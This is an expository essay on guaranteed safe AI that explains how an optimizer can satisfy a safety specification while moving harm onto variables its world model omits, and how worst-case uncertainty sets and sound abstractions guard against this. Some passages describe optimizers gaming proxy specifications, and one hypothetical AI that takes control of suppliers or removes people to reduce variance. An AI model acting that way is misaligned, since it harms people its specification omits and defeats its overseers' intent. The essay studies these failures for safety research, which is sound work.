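# Uncertainty Sets over Unmodeled Variables as a Defense Against Harm Relocation

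## How harm moves into what a world model leaves out, and the proposed remedy

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers deploy an AI system only with a mathematical guarantee about its effects on the world. The guarantee may be a proof that the system never breaks a stated rule, or an upper bound on the probability that it does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the family by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect a chosen list of state variables. The safety specification formally states, in the same variables, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks or bounds how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

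A specification can only mention what the world model represents. An optimizer (any process that searches for the plan with the highest score) can therefore satisfy the specification while harming something the model has no variable for. One proposed defense is to require that a plan be safe for every value the missing variables could take.

### Guarantees relative to a model

Most safety testing of AI systems does without a world model. An evaluator puts a finite list of questions to the system, estimates how often the answers are unsafe, and approves the system if the rate is low enough. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), asked for a bound of a different form:

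for every C in I: P(the system's trajectory in C is unsafe) ≤ p%

Here I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions for the deployment, and a trajectory is the course of events that follows. No test suite can cover infinitely many conditions, so the bound requires a proof, and a proof about events in the world must rely on a model of the world. A specification limited to inputs and outputs can express some useful properties, such as robustness to small changes in the input, but Dalrymple points out that it can't express any physical kind of safety.

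Dalrymple and colleagues ask only that the model be detailed enough to state the specifications of interest, so it doesn't have to be complete. They note that a more abstract model can be easier to verify but less accurate. A complete model may be impossible anyway. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, took the case of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic and doubted that anyone could even list all the variables of its environment, let alone model their behavior. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its priorities but acknowledges that they remain hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to recent methods that learn a world model together with a measurable abstraction error, which is the gap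 between the simplified model and the system it simplifies. Learned models may help, but nobody can measure this error for a quantity that isn't observed.

Every usable model lumps situations together. If a model of a city records only the average pollution that residents breathe, the state "average 9.5" covers many detailed situations, or sub-states. In some of them everyone breathes 9.5, while in others most people breathe much less and a few breathe far more.

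### A city with two districts

Suppose 90% of the city's residents live in a large district and 10% in a small one. An optimizer chooses between two plans for running the city's industry, aiming to maximize output. The world model records mean pollution exposure, and the safety specification requires that mean to be at most 10.

| | Exposure, large district (90%) | Exposure, small district (10%) | Mean exposure | Output |
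|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 100 |
| Plan B | 5 | 50 | 9.5 | 130 |

Plan B's mean is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5. Both plans meet the specification, but B yields more, so the optimizer picks B. The small district's exposure is then five times the limit the specification's author had in mind.

*Slack* is the freedom an optimizer has to vary unmodeled variables while still meeting the specification. If a is exposure in the large district and b is exposure in the small one, the specification allows every pair with 0.9a + 0.1b ≤ 10. When a is 5, b can rise to 55, and when a is 0, b can rise to 100. Smaller groups count for less in the mean, so the specification allows them higher exposure. The ceiling for a group that makes up a share s of the population is 10/s, so a neighborhood with 1% of the residents could face an exposure of 1,000.

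In *harm relocation*, optimization under a specification uses that slack, shifting harm from variables the specification constrains to variables it does not. The cap on the mean helps cause this shift. Plan B spares the large district because its residents account for nine tenths of the measured quantity, and pollution adds least to that quantity where few people live. Russell (2014) described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine*. If an objective depends on only k of a system's n variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and one of those variables may be something people care about. A later theorem gives conditions under which optimization drives omitted attributes to their minimum.

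Tightening the cap on the mean doesn't work well. A cap of 9 would exclude Plan B and keep Plan A, but it would also allow a plan with exposures of 4 in the large district and 50 in the small one, whose mean is 8.6. To ensure through the mean alone that the small district never exceeds 10, the city would have to lower the cap to 1, because a small district at 10 and a large one at 0 already average 1. Plan A would then be excluded because its mean is nine times that cap, even though it is harmless by the intended standard.

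The model correctly predicts a mean of 9.5 under Plan B, so model error isn't the problem either. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple discount for model error: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that gives about 90%. This discount doesn't address Plan B, which passes even when ε is zero.

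### The constraint with the missing variable put back

The original specification has the form

harm(x) ≤ h

where x stands for what the model records about a plan's consequences and h is the limit. The proposed remedy replaces it with

harm(x, z) ≤ h for every z in Z

where z is an unmodeled variable and Z is the *uncertainty set*, the collection of values for which safety must hold. This is a *worst-case constraint*. It amounts to requiring that the largest value of harm(x, z) over the set stay within h, and it asks nobody to say how probable each z is.

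In the city, let z be the district, so that Z = {large, small}. Plan A gives 9 in each district and passes. Plan B gives 5 in the large district and 50 in the small one, so it fails on the small district. This leaves only Plan A, and the city gives up 30 units of output.

This version of the remedy requires information that the original model lacked. The verifier must be told that there are two districts and how much exposure each plan causes in each, but not which district any given resident lives in. If it has only the mean, Z could contain every split of exposure between the districts that is consistent with that mean. A mean of 9 is consistent with 0 in the large district and 90 in the small one, so Plan A would fail too, as would every other plan with a mean above 1. Rejecting safe actions because some member of the set makes them look unsafe is called *conservatism*.

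A planner could shrink the set by assuming that no district's exposure exceeds the mean by more than 10%. Plan A then has a worst case of 9.9 and passes, while Plan B has a worst case of 10.45 and fails, but only by luck. The plan with exposures of 4 and 50 has a mean of 8.6 and a computed worst case of 9.46, so the verifier approves it, even though the assumption is false for that plan and the small district still breathes 50. The guarantee depends on *containment*, the condition that the true value lies inside the set, and no calculation inside the model can establish it.

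The contents of Z depend on what the model leaves out. Z may contain sub-states, where each z is one of the detailed situations that the model lumps into a single state. It may contain subpopulations, such as the districts, where each z is a group that the model counts only as part of an average. It may also contain probability distributions. Suppose the small district's exposure under some plan is 5 when the wind blows away from it and 20 when the wind blows toward it, and the model has no variable for wind. A planner who puts the chance of bad wind at 25% expects an exposure of 8.75 and approves the plan. A planner who says only that the chance is between 10% and 40% has a set of distributions with expected exposures from 6.5 to 11, so the plan fails the constraint because the upper end exceeds 10. If the set contained every possible distribution, the worst expected exposure would be the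 worst exposure, 20. Using a set of distributions can therefore be as cautious as using a set of plain values, or less cautious.

### What the 2024 framework proposes

Dalrymple and colleagues build such sets into their definition of a guaranteed safe system. The definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, "if feasible conservatively overapproximated". Seshia and colleagues describe an overapproximate model as one that may include more behaviors of the environment than are really possible. If the system is safe under all of them, it is safe under the real ones. The formal definition allows for this by having the world model return a set of probability distributions over what happens next, given a state and an action, instead of the single distribution an ordinary probabilistic model would return. Dalrymple and colleagues give the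 example of a credal set, which is a closed convex set of distributions.

They apply the idea most concretely to people. A guaranteed safe system will often need a model of human behavior, and they doubt that anyone can build one that is both accurate and open to inspection, since such a model would amount to a general intelligence. They propose using nondeterminism in the automata theory sense, meaning a range of possibilities with no probabilities attached. The world model gives a set of possible behaviors for each person, and the verifier must validate the specification for every behavior in the set.

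Both proposals rely on a distinction between Bayesian uncertainty, where each possibility has a probability, and *Knightian uncertainty*, where there are no grounds to assign a single probability. Dalrymple and colleagues call handling the two together a key challenge for world models, one that physics alone won't remove. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law, so a modeler must infer them from data and treat the remaining uncertainty with suitable caution. In his programme document, Dalrymple gives a more mathematical reason to keep Knightian uncertainty, which is that some spaces of possibilities come with no probability measure, or even a natural notion of "uniform" from which to build one.

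The same document contains a sample specification that limits to one in ten thousand the probability that the AI system harms anyone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Because this rule applies to each person, it does not allow trading a small district against a large one, as in Plan B. But the verifier can apply it only if the world model has a variable for each person's condition, which a model that records only the mean lacks.

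At its widest, the uncertainty set would include all possible worlds. This is the top of the 2024 framework's scale of world models, which ranks approaches by how much safety each would grant if it succeeded. At that level there is no world model, and the specification must hold in every possible world. Just below are models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law, which means roughly that the simplified model's predictions cover everything the detailed system can do. The framework suggests the highest level for a system's sensors but says that social phenomena can't be treated with that rigor. Seshia and colleagues had already warned that for something like city traffic, an overapproximate model may produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. They proposed that the system identify the assumptions its safety depends on and monitor them while it runs. The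 2024 framework also includes run-time monitoring, with a trustworthy backup system that takes over when the model proves wrong. For the city, monitoring would mean putting a sensor in every district to check that none goes more than 10% above the mean, at which point the city might as well include the districts in the model.

The 2024 paper proposes all of this as a response to ignorance about the world. It also discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and warns that a proxy for harm may diverge from real harm under strong optimization. Mean exposure is such a proxy. The paper treats this risk as a reason to make specifications highly accurate. Using overapproximation and sets of behaviors against an optimizer that moves harm onto unrecorded people is an application of the paper's proposals, and the paper itself does not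 discuss slack, harm relocation or the two-district city.

Worst-case reasoning has some justification here because a search over plans tends to select those whose savings come from harm the specification misses. Bad values of z are therefore more common among the selected plans than among plans in general. The same reasoning can seem too cautious when the unknown is the weather, which does not depend on the plan chosen.

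ARIA's programme still pursues the underlying mathematics, but its priorities have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and that he had stopped selecting a team to build specialized AI for the workflow. In May 2026, the second version of the programme document, by Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, redirected the £18 million set aside for building that AI to tools for modeling and verification. It still aims for a single framework for Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and it lists "imprecise probabilistic models", which use sets of distributions, as a frontier that verification has yet to reach. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity.

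### Specifications that an optimizer can finish satisfying

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose that a safety specification not contain unbounded evaluations of the state of the world, because it should be possible to satisfy the specification completely and so relieve the pressure to optimize. This bears on relocation because an optimizer told to maximize output never finishes. After Plan B there may be a plan that yields 131, and the optimizer keeps searching for it through whatever slack remains.

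In the city example, though, both plans fully satisfy the safety specification. The pressure to relocate harm comes from the output objective, so the proposal helps only if the task is bounded too. An earlier plan of Dalrymple's, which *Safety first* quotes, took this approach by specifying the absence of catastrophe and perhaps a handful of bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water. If the city's task is to produce at least 100 units, Plan A completes it, and the optimizer gains nothing from Plan B's extra 30 units. But nothing in the task steers the optimizer away from Plan B either, so ruling that plan out still requires a constraint on the small district.

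There is also some doubt about whether a modest target really ends the pressure. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, begins from Russell's statement and grants that an AI system with an ordinary goal, such as making 15 widgets, would seem to have little use for extreme measures. It then gives the system the objective −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets made. The expected value of that objective is

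−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

An ordinary, efficient factory brings the second term to zero. The first term remains because random events make production vary. The system can always gain a little by reducing this variation further, whether by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers or, in the extreme, removing people who might interfere.

The argument is sound for that objective, which is bounded above by zero but never reaches zero in a world with any randomness. Dalrymple and colleagues, however, ask for an objective that can be completely satisfied, and they treat boundedness as the minimum requirement for that. A system can fully meet a target such as "output of at least 100 with probability 95%" while leaving some variation, and further control then gains it nothing. Raising the required probability to 99.9999% would bring back the city's variance problem.

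## Theorems on omitted variables and on what a worst-case constraint guarantees

In the city example, harm moved to the small district because the invented numbers made that advantageous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that across a broad class of problems, optimizers sacrifice what their objectives leave out. This sacrifice doesn't always make people worse off, and they also worked out when it does.

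### Attributes that the objective omits

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes. The human's utility U is strictly increasing in every attribute. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, where C is also strictly increasing in every attribute. This constraint works like a budget, because raising any attribute uses some of it and lowering any attribute frees some. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. The human can change the world only through a robot, and gives it a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L. The robot moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

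Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender that has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the budget limits the sum of their squares to 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 1 and the other two at 7, which uses the whole budget and gives a utility of 16. If the robot shifts resources evenly toward revenue and engagement, utility first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes equal 5, so early results would look like a success. Utility then falls to about 14.1 by the time diversity and well-being reach zero.

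By Theorem 1, if the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. Suppose instead that an omitted attribute k ended above its bound. The robot could then lower k slightly and use the freed budget to raise a mentioned attribute j. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy utility, so the optimization could not have converged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and note that the final state may even be optimal. In the recommender example, if diversity and well-being could not fall below 5, the same robot would stop with all four attributes at 5, which is the best feasible state. The damage depends on how bad it is for an attribute to reach its lower bound.

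Theorem 2 therefore adds a condition on the lower bound. It assumes that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Then for any u, any continuous, strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and any omitted attribute k, there is a threshold B such that if the attribute's lower bound bₖ is less than B, fully optimizing the proxy brings utility down to u or lower.

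The proof uses the same exchange. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states worth at least u has the highest proxy utility. If bₖ is low enough, the robot can start from that state, lower k a little more and raise j. The resulting state has a higher proxy utility than any feasible state worth at least u, so a robot that fully optimizes the proxy must end up below u. Compactness is also necessary. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy and a route along which utility keeps returning to u or above.

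Diminishing returns are nearly enough for compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the budget that increase uses. Compactness holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows, provided that utility and budget are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and that the budget used per unit of increase never approaches zero for any attribute.

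These theorems concern objectives, whereas a safety specification is a constraint, but the exchange in Theorem 1 often works for constraints too. Suppose a specification sets minimum levels for the recorded attributes, and the optimizer maximizes one of them, output. Lowering an unrecorded attribute to raise output violates none of the minimums, so the same proof applies. The cap on mean exposure is a milder case because it still limits the small district's exposure to 100.

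The strongest assumption is the shared budget, which implies that the robot can convert a loss in any omitted attribute into a gain in any mentioned one. Cleaner air in the small district plausibly competes with industrial output, but many other things people value don't, and the theorem gives no reason to expect an optimizer to degrade those. The theorem also assumes that the proxy rewards every further increase in the mentioned attributes. If the task is bounded, the robot gains nothing from further exchanges once the task is complete.

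### Remedies within the model

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider making the robot hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. The human can then set the proxy equal to U with those attributes fixed, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In practice, the robot would have to avoid disturbing many attributes that nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult.

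They also consider letting the human replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. If the human plans for the worst case, the best policy is to switch the robot off immediately, for a gain of zero. The robot might raise an attribute in the proxy by ε while lowering an omitted one by 1/ε, and for small enough ε, running it for any length of time leaves the human worse off. Here the set of behaviors to guard against is so wide that it includes pointless destruction, which rules out any useful operation of the robot.

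Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by narrowing that set. They assume an efficient robot, which lowers omitted attributes only to raise the proxy. The human can then guarantee improvement near the current state by choosing the J most sensitive attributes for the proxy, provided the robot moves slowly enough for the human to keep updating the choice. This works until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. If the human instead updates the proxy so that it always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the others stay fixed, the process converges to the best feasible state.

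All of this assumes a well-informed human who sees the full state of the world, knows U, and leaves attributes out only because the proxy can't include them all. A city that has district data but hasn't written it into its specification fits this assumption, but one that never measured its districts doesn't and would have to rely on an uncertainty set.

### The guarantee and its one condition

Let a be an action and let z*(a) be the value that the unmodeled variable really takes if the system performs a. The verifier permits a only if harm(a, z) ≤ h for every z in Z(a), where the uncertainty set may now vary with the action. If containment holds, z*(a) lies in Z(a), and two lines give the guarantee:

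harm(a, z*(a)) ≤ the largest harm(a, z) over Z(a), because z*(a) belongs to the set

the largest harm(a, z) over Z(a) ≤ h, because the verifier permitted a

So no permitted action causes harm above h, however capable the optimizer is and whatever its objective. The constraint also blocks the exchange in Theorem 1 for the variables in the set, since the verifier rejects any plan that degrades them past the limit. The optimizer may still push harm up to h if doing so improves its objective, so h has to be a level people can accept.

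Containment has to hold for the action the optimizer selects, so holding for most actions is not enough. Suppose 1,000 plans pass the verifier and containment fails for only one, which has the highest output because it saves money by polluting an unmonitored place. A random choice would select that plan one time in a thousand, but an optimizer that maximizes output will always select it.

Statistical guarantees have the same problem. Suppose the true value for any single action fixed in advance falls outside the set with probability at most δ. The probability that this happens for at least one of N candidate actions can be as high as Nδ. If δ is 0.001 and there are 1,000 candidates, that bound is 1, so the guarantee gives no protection if the features that raise an action's score also tend to put its true value outside the set.

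### Why the set must depend on the action

A planner will usually want to base the uncertainty set on data. Suppose the city has years of records in which no district's exposure exceeded 1.6 times the city mean, and now limits exposure in any single district to 15. The planner computes each plan's worst case as 1.6 times its mean exposure.

| | Large district | Small district | Mean | Computed worst case | Verdict at a limit of 15 |
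|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 14.4 | passes |
| Plan B | 5 | 50 | 9.5 | 15.2 | fails |
| Variant of Plan B | 5 | 45 | 9 | 14.4 | passes |

Plan B fails by only 0.2, although its true ratio is about 5.3. The variant lowers the mean by half a point and passes, even though the small district is at three times the limit. The verifier cannot distinguish the variant from Plan A.

Even if the records are perfectly accurate, a new plan could push the ratio above 1.6. The ratio stayed below that level because earlier planners had no reason to concentrate pollution in one place, but an optimizer searching under a cap on the mean does. A set fitted to past behavior can therefore fail because of the optimizer it is supposed to constrain. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related point about testing. They argue that powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, so developers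 should assume that the distribution of inputs will shift.

A fixed set wide enough for every possible plan would have to allow a ratio of 10. Plan A would then fail, as it did when the verifier knew only the mean.

The alternative is a set that changes with the plan. Suppose engineers can predict from a plan's factory locations what share of the city's total exposure will fall on the small district, to within 5 percentage points. Total exposure is exposure per person, added up over all residents. For Plan A they predict 10%, so the worst case is 15%, or an exposure of 13.5 in the small district, and the plan passes. For the variant of Plan B they predict 50%, so the worst case is 55%, or an exposure of 49.5, and the plan fails. This set is useful because it depends on where the plan puts its factories, which is what causes the harm.

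In operations research, uncertainty that depends on the decision is called endogenous. Nohadani and Sharma (2016), in *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, pointed out that standard robust optimization fixes its sets in advance and so can't represent it. They studied sets of the form

U(x) = {ξ : Dξ ≤ d + Δx}

where x is the decision, ξ is the uncertain quantity, and the matrix Δ describes how the decision moves the set's boundaries. In one of their examples, a traveler must choose a route when road lengths are uncertain. The route that is normally shortest has a length of 95 but a worst case of 127. Ordinary robust optimization finds a route with a worst case of about 110. If the traveler can also reduce the uncertainty on one road, the worst case drops to about 108, on a route whose normal length is hardly more than 95.

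This flexibility makes the best decision harder to find. Nohadani and Sharma proved that linear problems with such sets are NP-complete, even though they are tractable with fixed sets of the same shape. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, in the uncertainty set, which shrinks to a single favorable point exactly when the decisions solve it. Checking one proposed plan against its own set is still a linear problem, so the optimizer does most of the added computation, not the verifier.

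The 1.6 rule's limit on exposure rises and falls with the plan's mean, but this dependence on the action is only a matter of scale. *A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2020) shows that if an uncertain quantity lies between 0 and x, dividing it by x gives a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 whatever the decision is. Dividing by the mean likewise turns the 1.6 rule into a fixed set of ratios, which isn't enough because Plan B changes the ratio. Sets of probability distributions have the same weakness if they don't respond to the decision, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) reformulates the most common types so that they do.

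For harm relocation, the difficulty is supplying Δ. Nohadani and Sharma suggest estimating it from data or from the context of the application. That is reasonable when the decision is to buy a medical test or strengthen a road, because the planner acts to reduce uncertainty and has some idea of the effect. But when an optimizer exploits an unmodeled variable, the planner may not yet know that the plan is connected to the harm.

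### Harm outside the set

Even a well-chosen set covers only the variables its author thought of. Suppose the verifier now protects both districts, and the optimizer finds a Plan C that exposes each of them to 9 and yields 130. Plan C uses tall chimneys that carry the smoke to a village beyond the city limits. The worst-case constraint is satisfied for both districts, but the village is exposed to 60.

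Theorem 1 predicts this whenever the shared-budget assumption holds. It applies to any J below L, so protecting one more attribute doesn't change the result for those still unprotected. The added protection may increase the pressure on them, because the optimizer has lost an easier way to raise output.

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, described a similar effect in designed systems generally. Their model is a forest on a square grid, where each cell holds a tree or stays empty. A spark burns the whole connected patch of trees it hits, and the yield is the share of cells that still hold trees afterwards. In a randomly planted forest, yield increases with density until the trees join into one huge patch, after which fires destroy most of the gain. A forester who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better by leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks. On a 32 by 32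 grid, a simple procedure achieved yields above 0.9 by adding each tree where it most improved the expected yield.

Every firebreak takes up land that could hold trees, so the forester concentrates firebreaks where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken patches where sparks are rare. The forest is then robust to the sparks the forester planned for but extremely sensitive to other things. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through to the next patch. If sparks start landing evenly across the forest, large fires become more frequent than small ones, because more sparks land in the large patches.

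This supports one part of the claim about relocation, that an optimizer removes protection its objective doesn't reward, but it is weaker evidence for the rest. The forester doesn't choose where sparks land, so the optimized forest is only vulnerable, and the damage occurs if the world changes, whereas Plan C harms the village as soon as the city carries it out. Carlson and Doyle also wrote that the model is "emphatically not meant" to represent any specific system realistically, and their examples from power grids and computer networks illustrate the model but don't test it.

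The forester also differs in optimizing an average over likely sparks. A worst-case constraint would instead require that no single spark, wherever it lands, burn more than 5% of the forest. The forester would then need small patches everywhere, and it would no longer matter if the sparks moved. Events outside the set can still cause damage, but it is fairly contained. For example, a gap in one firebreak joins two patches, so a spark there could burn 10%. This fragility grows gradually, unlike the jump from 9 to 60 in the village.

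Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, raised a related objection by showing that the model's heavy tail of very large fires depends on a forester who is indifferent to risk. When they gave the forester a utility function that penalizes large losses more than proportionally, the average yield on a 128 by 128 grid fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with considerable risk aversion and to 0.888 with more, and fires that destroy everything disappeared. They conjectured that smaller patches would also limit the damage from faulty firebreaks and changed sparks, but they didn't test this, and they warned that the loss of yield could be larger in other models. They also noted that the sizes of real forest fires follow a quite different distribution from the one the model predicts.

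Carlson and Doyle had said that designers can gain robustness by giving up some yield. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) examined who would make that trade by letting populations of small forests mutate and compete. "Hares" survived or died according to the damage from one random spark per generation, while "tortoises" were scored on their average over all possible sparks. Hares stopped maintaining firebreaks where sparks were rare, and they outcompeted the tortoises for long periods until a rare spark killed nearly all of them. That spark had always been possible but had not occurred in the hares' recent history, much as no ratio above 1.6 appeared in the city's records. In a variant where sparks landed evenly, the forests developed a regular grid of firebreaks and almost never suffered mass extinctions.

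Fragility therefore depends heavily on what the optimization rewards. It may also depend on the number of optimizers. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) describes forests with several competing owners that stay robust to the expected sparks without becoming very fragile when the sparks change.

In some narrower settings, theorems show that the trade-off is unavoidable. Bode's integral formula, from control theory, implies that a feedback controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must, under standard conditions, amplify them at others. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, showed that general measures of robustness and performance cannot both be optimized in networks with linear dynamics. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*,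 treat such limits as signs of a general law, but they concede that each limit depends on its own assumptions and that an integrated theory doesn't yet exist. They also define a system's property as robust only with respect to a stated set of perturbations, which fits uncertainty sets well. By that definition, Plan C is robust for every resident of the city, but this claim doesn't cover the village until someone adds it to the set.

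## Proving safety for every hidden sub-state

Plan C harmed a village that the model left out entirely. Other omitted details belong to situations that the model records only coarsely. Engineers in formal verification have long dealt with such omissions, because they often have to merge states to make a model small enough to check.

### Markov decision processes and sound abstractions

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) has a set of states, the actions available in each state and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. A policy is a rule for picking actions. Given a policy, a verifier can work backward to calculate the chance of reaching a bad state. The chance within zero steps is 1 in a bad state and 0 elsewhere. The chance within n steps is the average of the chances within n − 1 steps at the possible next states. Repeating this calculation is called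 value iteration.

The work of proving safety grows with the number of states. Each yes-or-no variable doubles that number, so thirty of them produce over a billion states. Verifiers therefore group states into blocks and analyze the blocks.

Suppose the control system of a factory in the two-district city has a world model with one state called "running" and another called "toxic release". The "running" state does not record whether a filter is clean or clogged. When the filter is clean, the chance of a release is 1% per step, and when it is clogged, 8%. A modeler who knows that filters are usually clean might give "running" a single chance of 2% per step, which implies a risk of about 18% over ten steps. But a policy that saves money by leaving the filter clogged would have a real risk of 57% over those ten steps.

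A *sound abstraction* prevents this error, because the coarse model must allow everything that the detailed system can do. Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition formally. The detailed dynamics f: X → ΔX give, for each detailed state, a probability distribution over the next one. A relation a: X → 𝒫A links each detailed state to a set of coarse states, and g: A → ΔA gives the coarse dynamics. The abstraction is sound if

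f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

The left side is the result of taking a real step and then discarding the detail. The right side is the result of discarding the detail first, then taking a step in the coarse model. The symbol ⪯ means that the right side must include every outcome the left side can produce.

The condition is simpler if each detailed state belongs to exactly one block and the coarse model may return a set of distributions. Let [s] be the block containing s, let P(s, u) be the real distribution over next blocks after action u, and let G([s], u) be the set that the coarse model allows. Soundness then requires

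P(s, u) ∈ G([s], u) for every detailed state s and every action u

This is containment for a single step. In the factory, G has to include both the 1% and the 8% distributions. The sets of possible human behaviors in the 2024 framework work the same way.

Containment at every step is enough for a guarantee over many steps. Let Uₙ(B) be the highest chance of harm within n steps that the coarse model allows from block B, and suppose that Uₙ₋₁ is never below the true chance. The true chance within n steps from s is an average of the true chances within n − 1 steps from the next states. Replacing those chances with the values of Uₙ₋₁ cannot lower the average. Replacing P(s, u) with the worst distribution in G([s], u) cannot lower it either, and the result is at most Uₙ([s]). Uₙ is therefore never below the true chance, and the same argument applies to n + 1.

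This argument works only if the states in each block are either all bad or all acceptable. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker assume this in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* by making the target states a block of their own. The city model that records only mean exposure breaks the assumption, because "average 9.5" covers both harmless situations and the one where exposure in the small district is 50. A verifier could keep the proof sound by counting the whole block as bad, but it would then have to reject Plan A's block too. These methods therefore suit hidden details, such as the filter, that change the chance of a recorded harm. If the harm itself is unrecorded, the model first needs a variable for it.

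### Probability intervals for merged states

Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, replaced each transition probability with an interval. The resulting model represents every ordinary MDP whose probabilities lie within the intervals. Dean, Givan and Leach (1997), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to obtain such intervals by merging states into blocks. For each action and each pair of blocks, the verifier finds the lowest and highest probability of moving to the second block among the states in the first.

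Suppose the factory can also go into standby, where it is safe for good.

| | Release | Standby | Keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean filter | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Clogged filter | 8% | 30% | 62% |
| Interval for the merged state | 1–8% | 10–30% | 62–89% |

Interval value iteration finds the worst distribution within these intervals. It gives each outcome its minimum probability, which uses 73%, and assigns the remaining 27 percentage points to the most dangerous outcomes first. Release gets 7 points, reaching its maximum of 8%. Running gets the other 20, for a total of 82%, and standby stays at 10%. The algorithm updates each block's risk using this distribution, ranks the blocks by danger again and repeats. Over ten steps, it reaches a bound of 38%.

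But no filter behaves like that. A clogged filter causes a release 8% of the time, but it also sends the factory into standby 30% of the time. If the verifier kept the first two rows of the table and used whichever was worse at each step, the bound would be 21%. Intervals need only two numbers per transition, but they don't record which transition probabilities occur together.

Dean and colleagues proved that the interval bounds hold for the detailed system, even though that system is usually not a member of the family. In every member, "running" has one fixed chance of release, but in the real factory that chance depends on the filter. The bounds still hold because the calculation assumes the worst distribution at every step.

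The intervals are narrow if the merged states behave alike. Dean and colleagues let the verifier choose a tolerance ε and merge states into a block only if their transition probabilities differ by at most ε. A smaller ε gives tighter bounds but usually more blocks. They proved that deciding whether a partition below a given size exists is NP-complete, even when the smallest one is manageable, so their algorithm relies on heuristics. The algorithm produced much smaller models in their tests, but they called the test problems "toy" and doubted the value of the results.

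Another approach gives a block the average behavior of its members and then bounds the error. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) measures how far apart two states are by comparing their rewards and transitions. If every state in a block lies within ε of a chosen one, the block's optimal value differs from any member's by at most

2ε / (c(1 − γ))

where c is the weight that the measure gives to rewards, and γ is the discount factor, by which each step counts less than the one before. With γ at 0.9 and c at 0.1, the bound is 200ε. It grows as γ approaches 1, so a small error per step can make a long-range prediction useless.

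Discounting is awkward for safety because a toxic release in step 50 is as bad as one in step 1. *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (Wu and Koutsoukos, 2007) drops discounting and proves that interval value iteration still converges for the probability of ever reaching a given set of states, and that the number of iterations is polynomial in the size of the model.

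### An opponent who picks the sub-state

The original model leaves some choices open, such as which action comes next or how long a message takes. Merging states also leaves open which sub-state the system is in. Kwiatkowska and colleagues assign these two kinds of choice to different players in a game. In each round, player 1 picks a sub-state from the current block, player 2 picks one of the options available in that sub-state, and chance determines the next block. The game keeps each sub-state's own distributions, so it yields the tighter bound of 21% for the factory.

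Separating the players also makes the results more informative. In one of the paper's small examples, the true probability of reaching a target ranges from 0.789 to 0.947, depending on which actions are chosen. The game places the minimum between 0.7 and 0.889 and the maximum between 0.889 and 1. Without the separation, a verifier would learn only that both lie between 0.7 and 1.

Their case study was Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a device joining a network choose its own address. The device picks an address at random and sends four messages to ask whether another device is using it. Messages can get lost, so the device may end up with an address that is already taken. With eight existing devices and 64 addresses, the detailed model has 838,905 states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues reduced it to 881 by recording only whether an address is free or taken, and how many devices have yet to receive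 a message.

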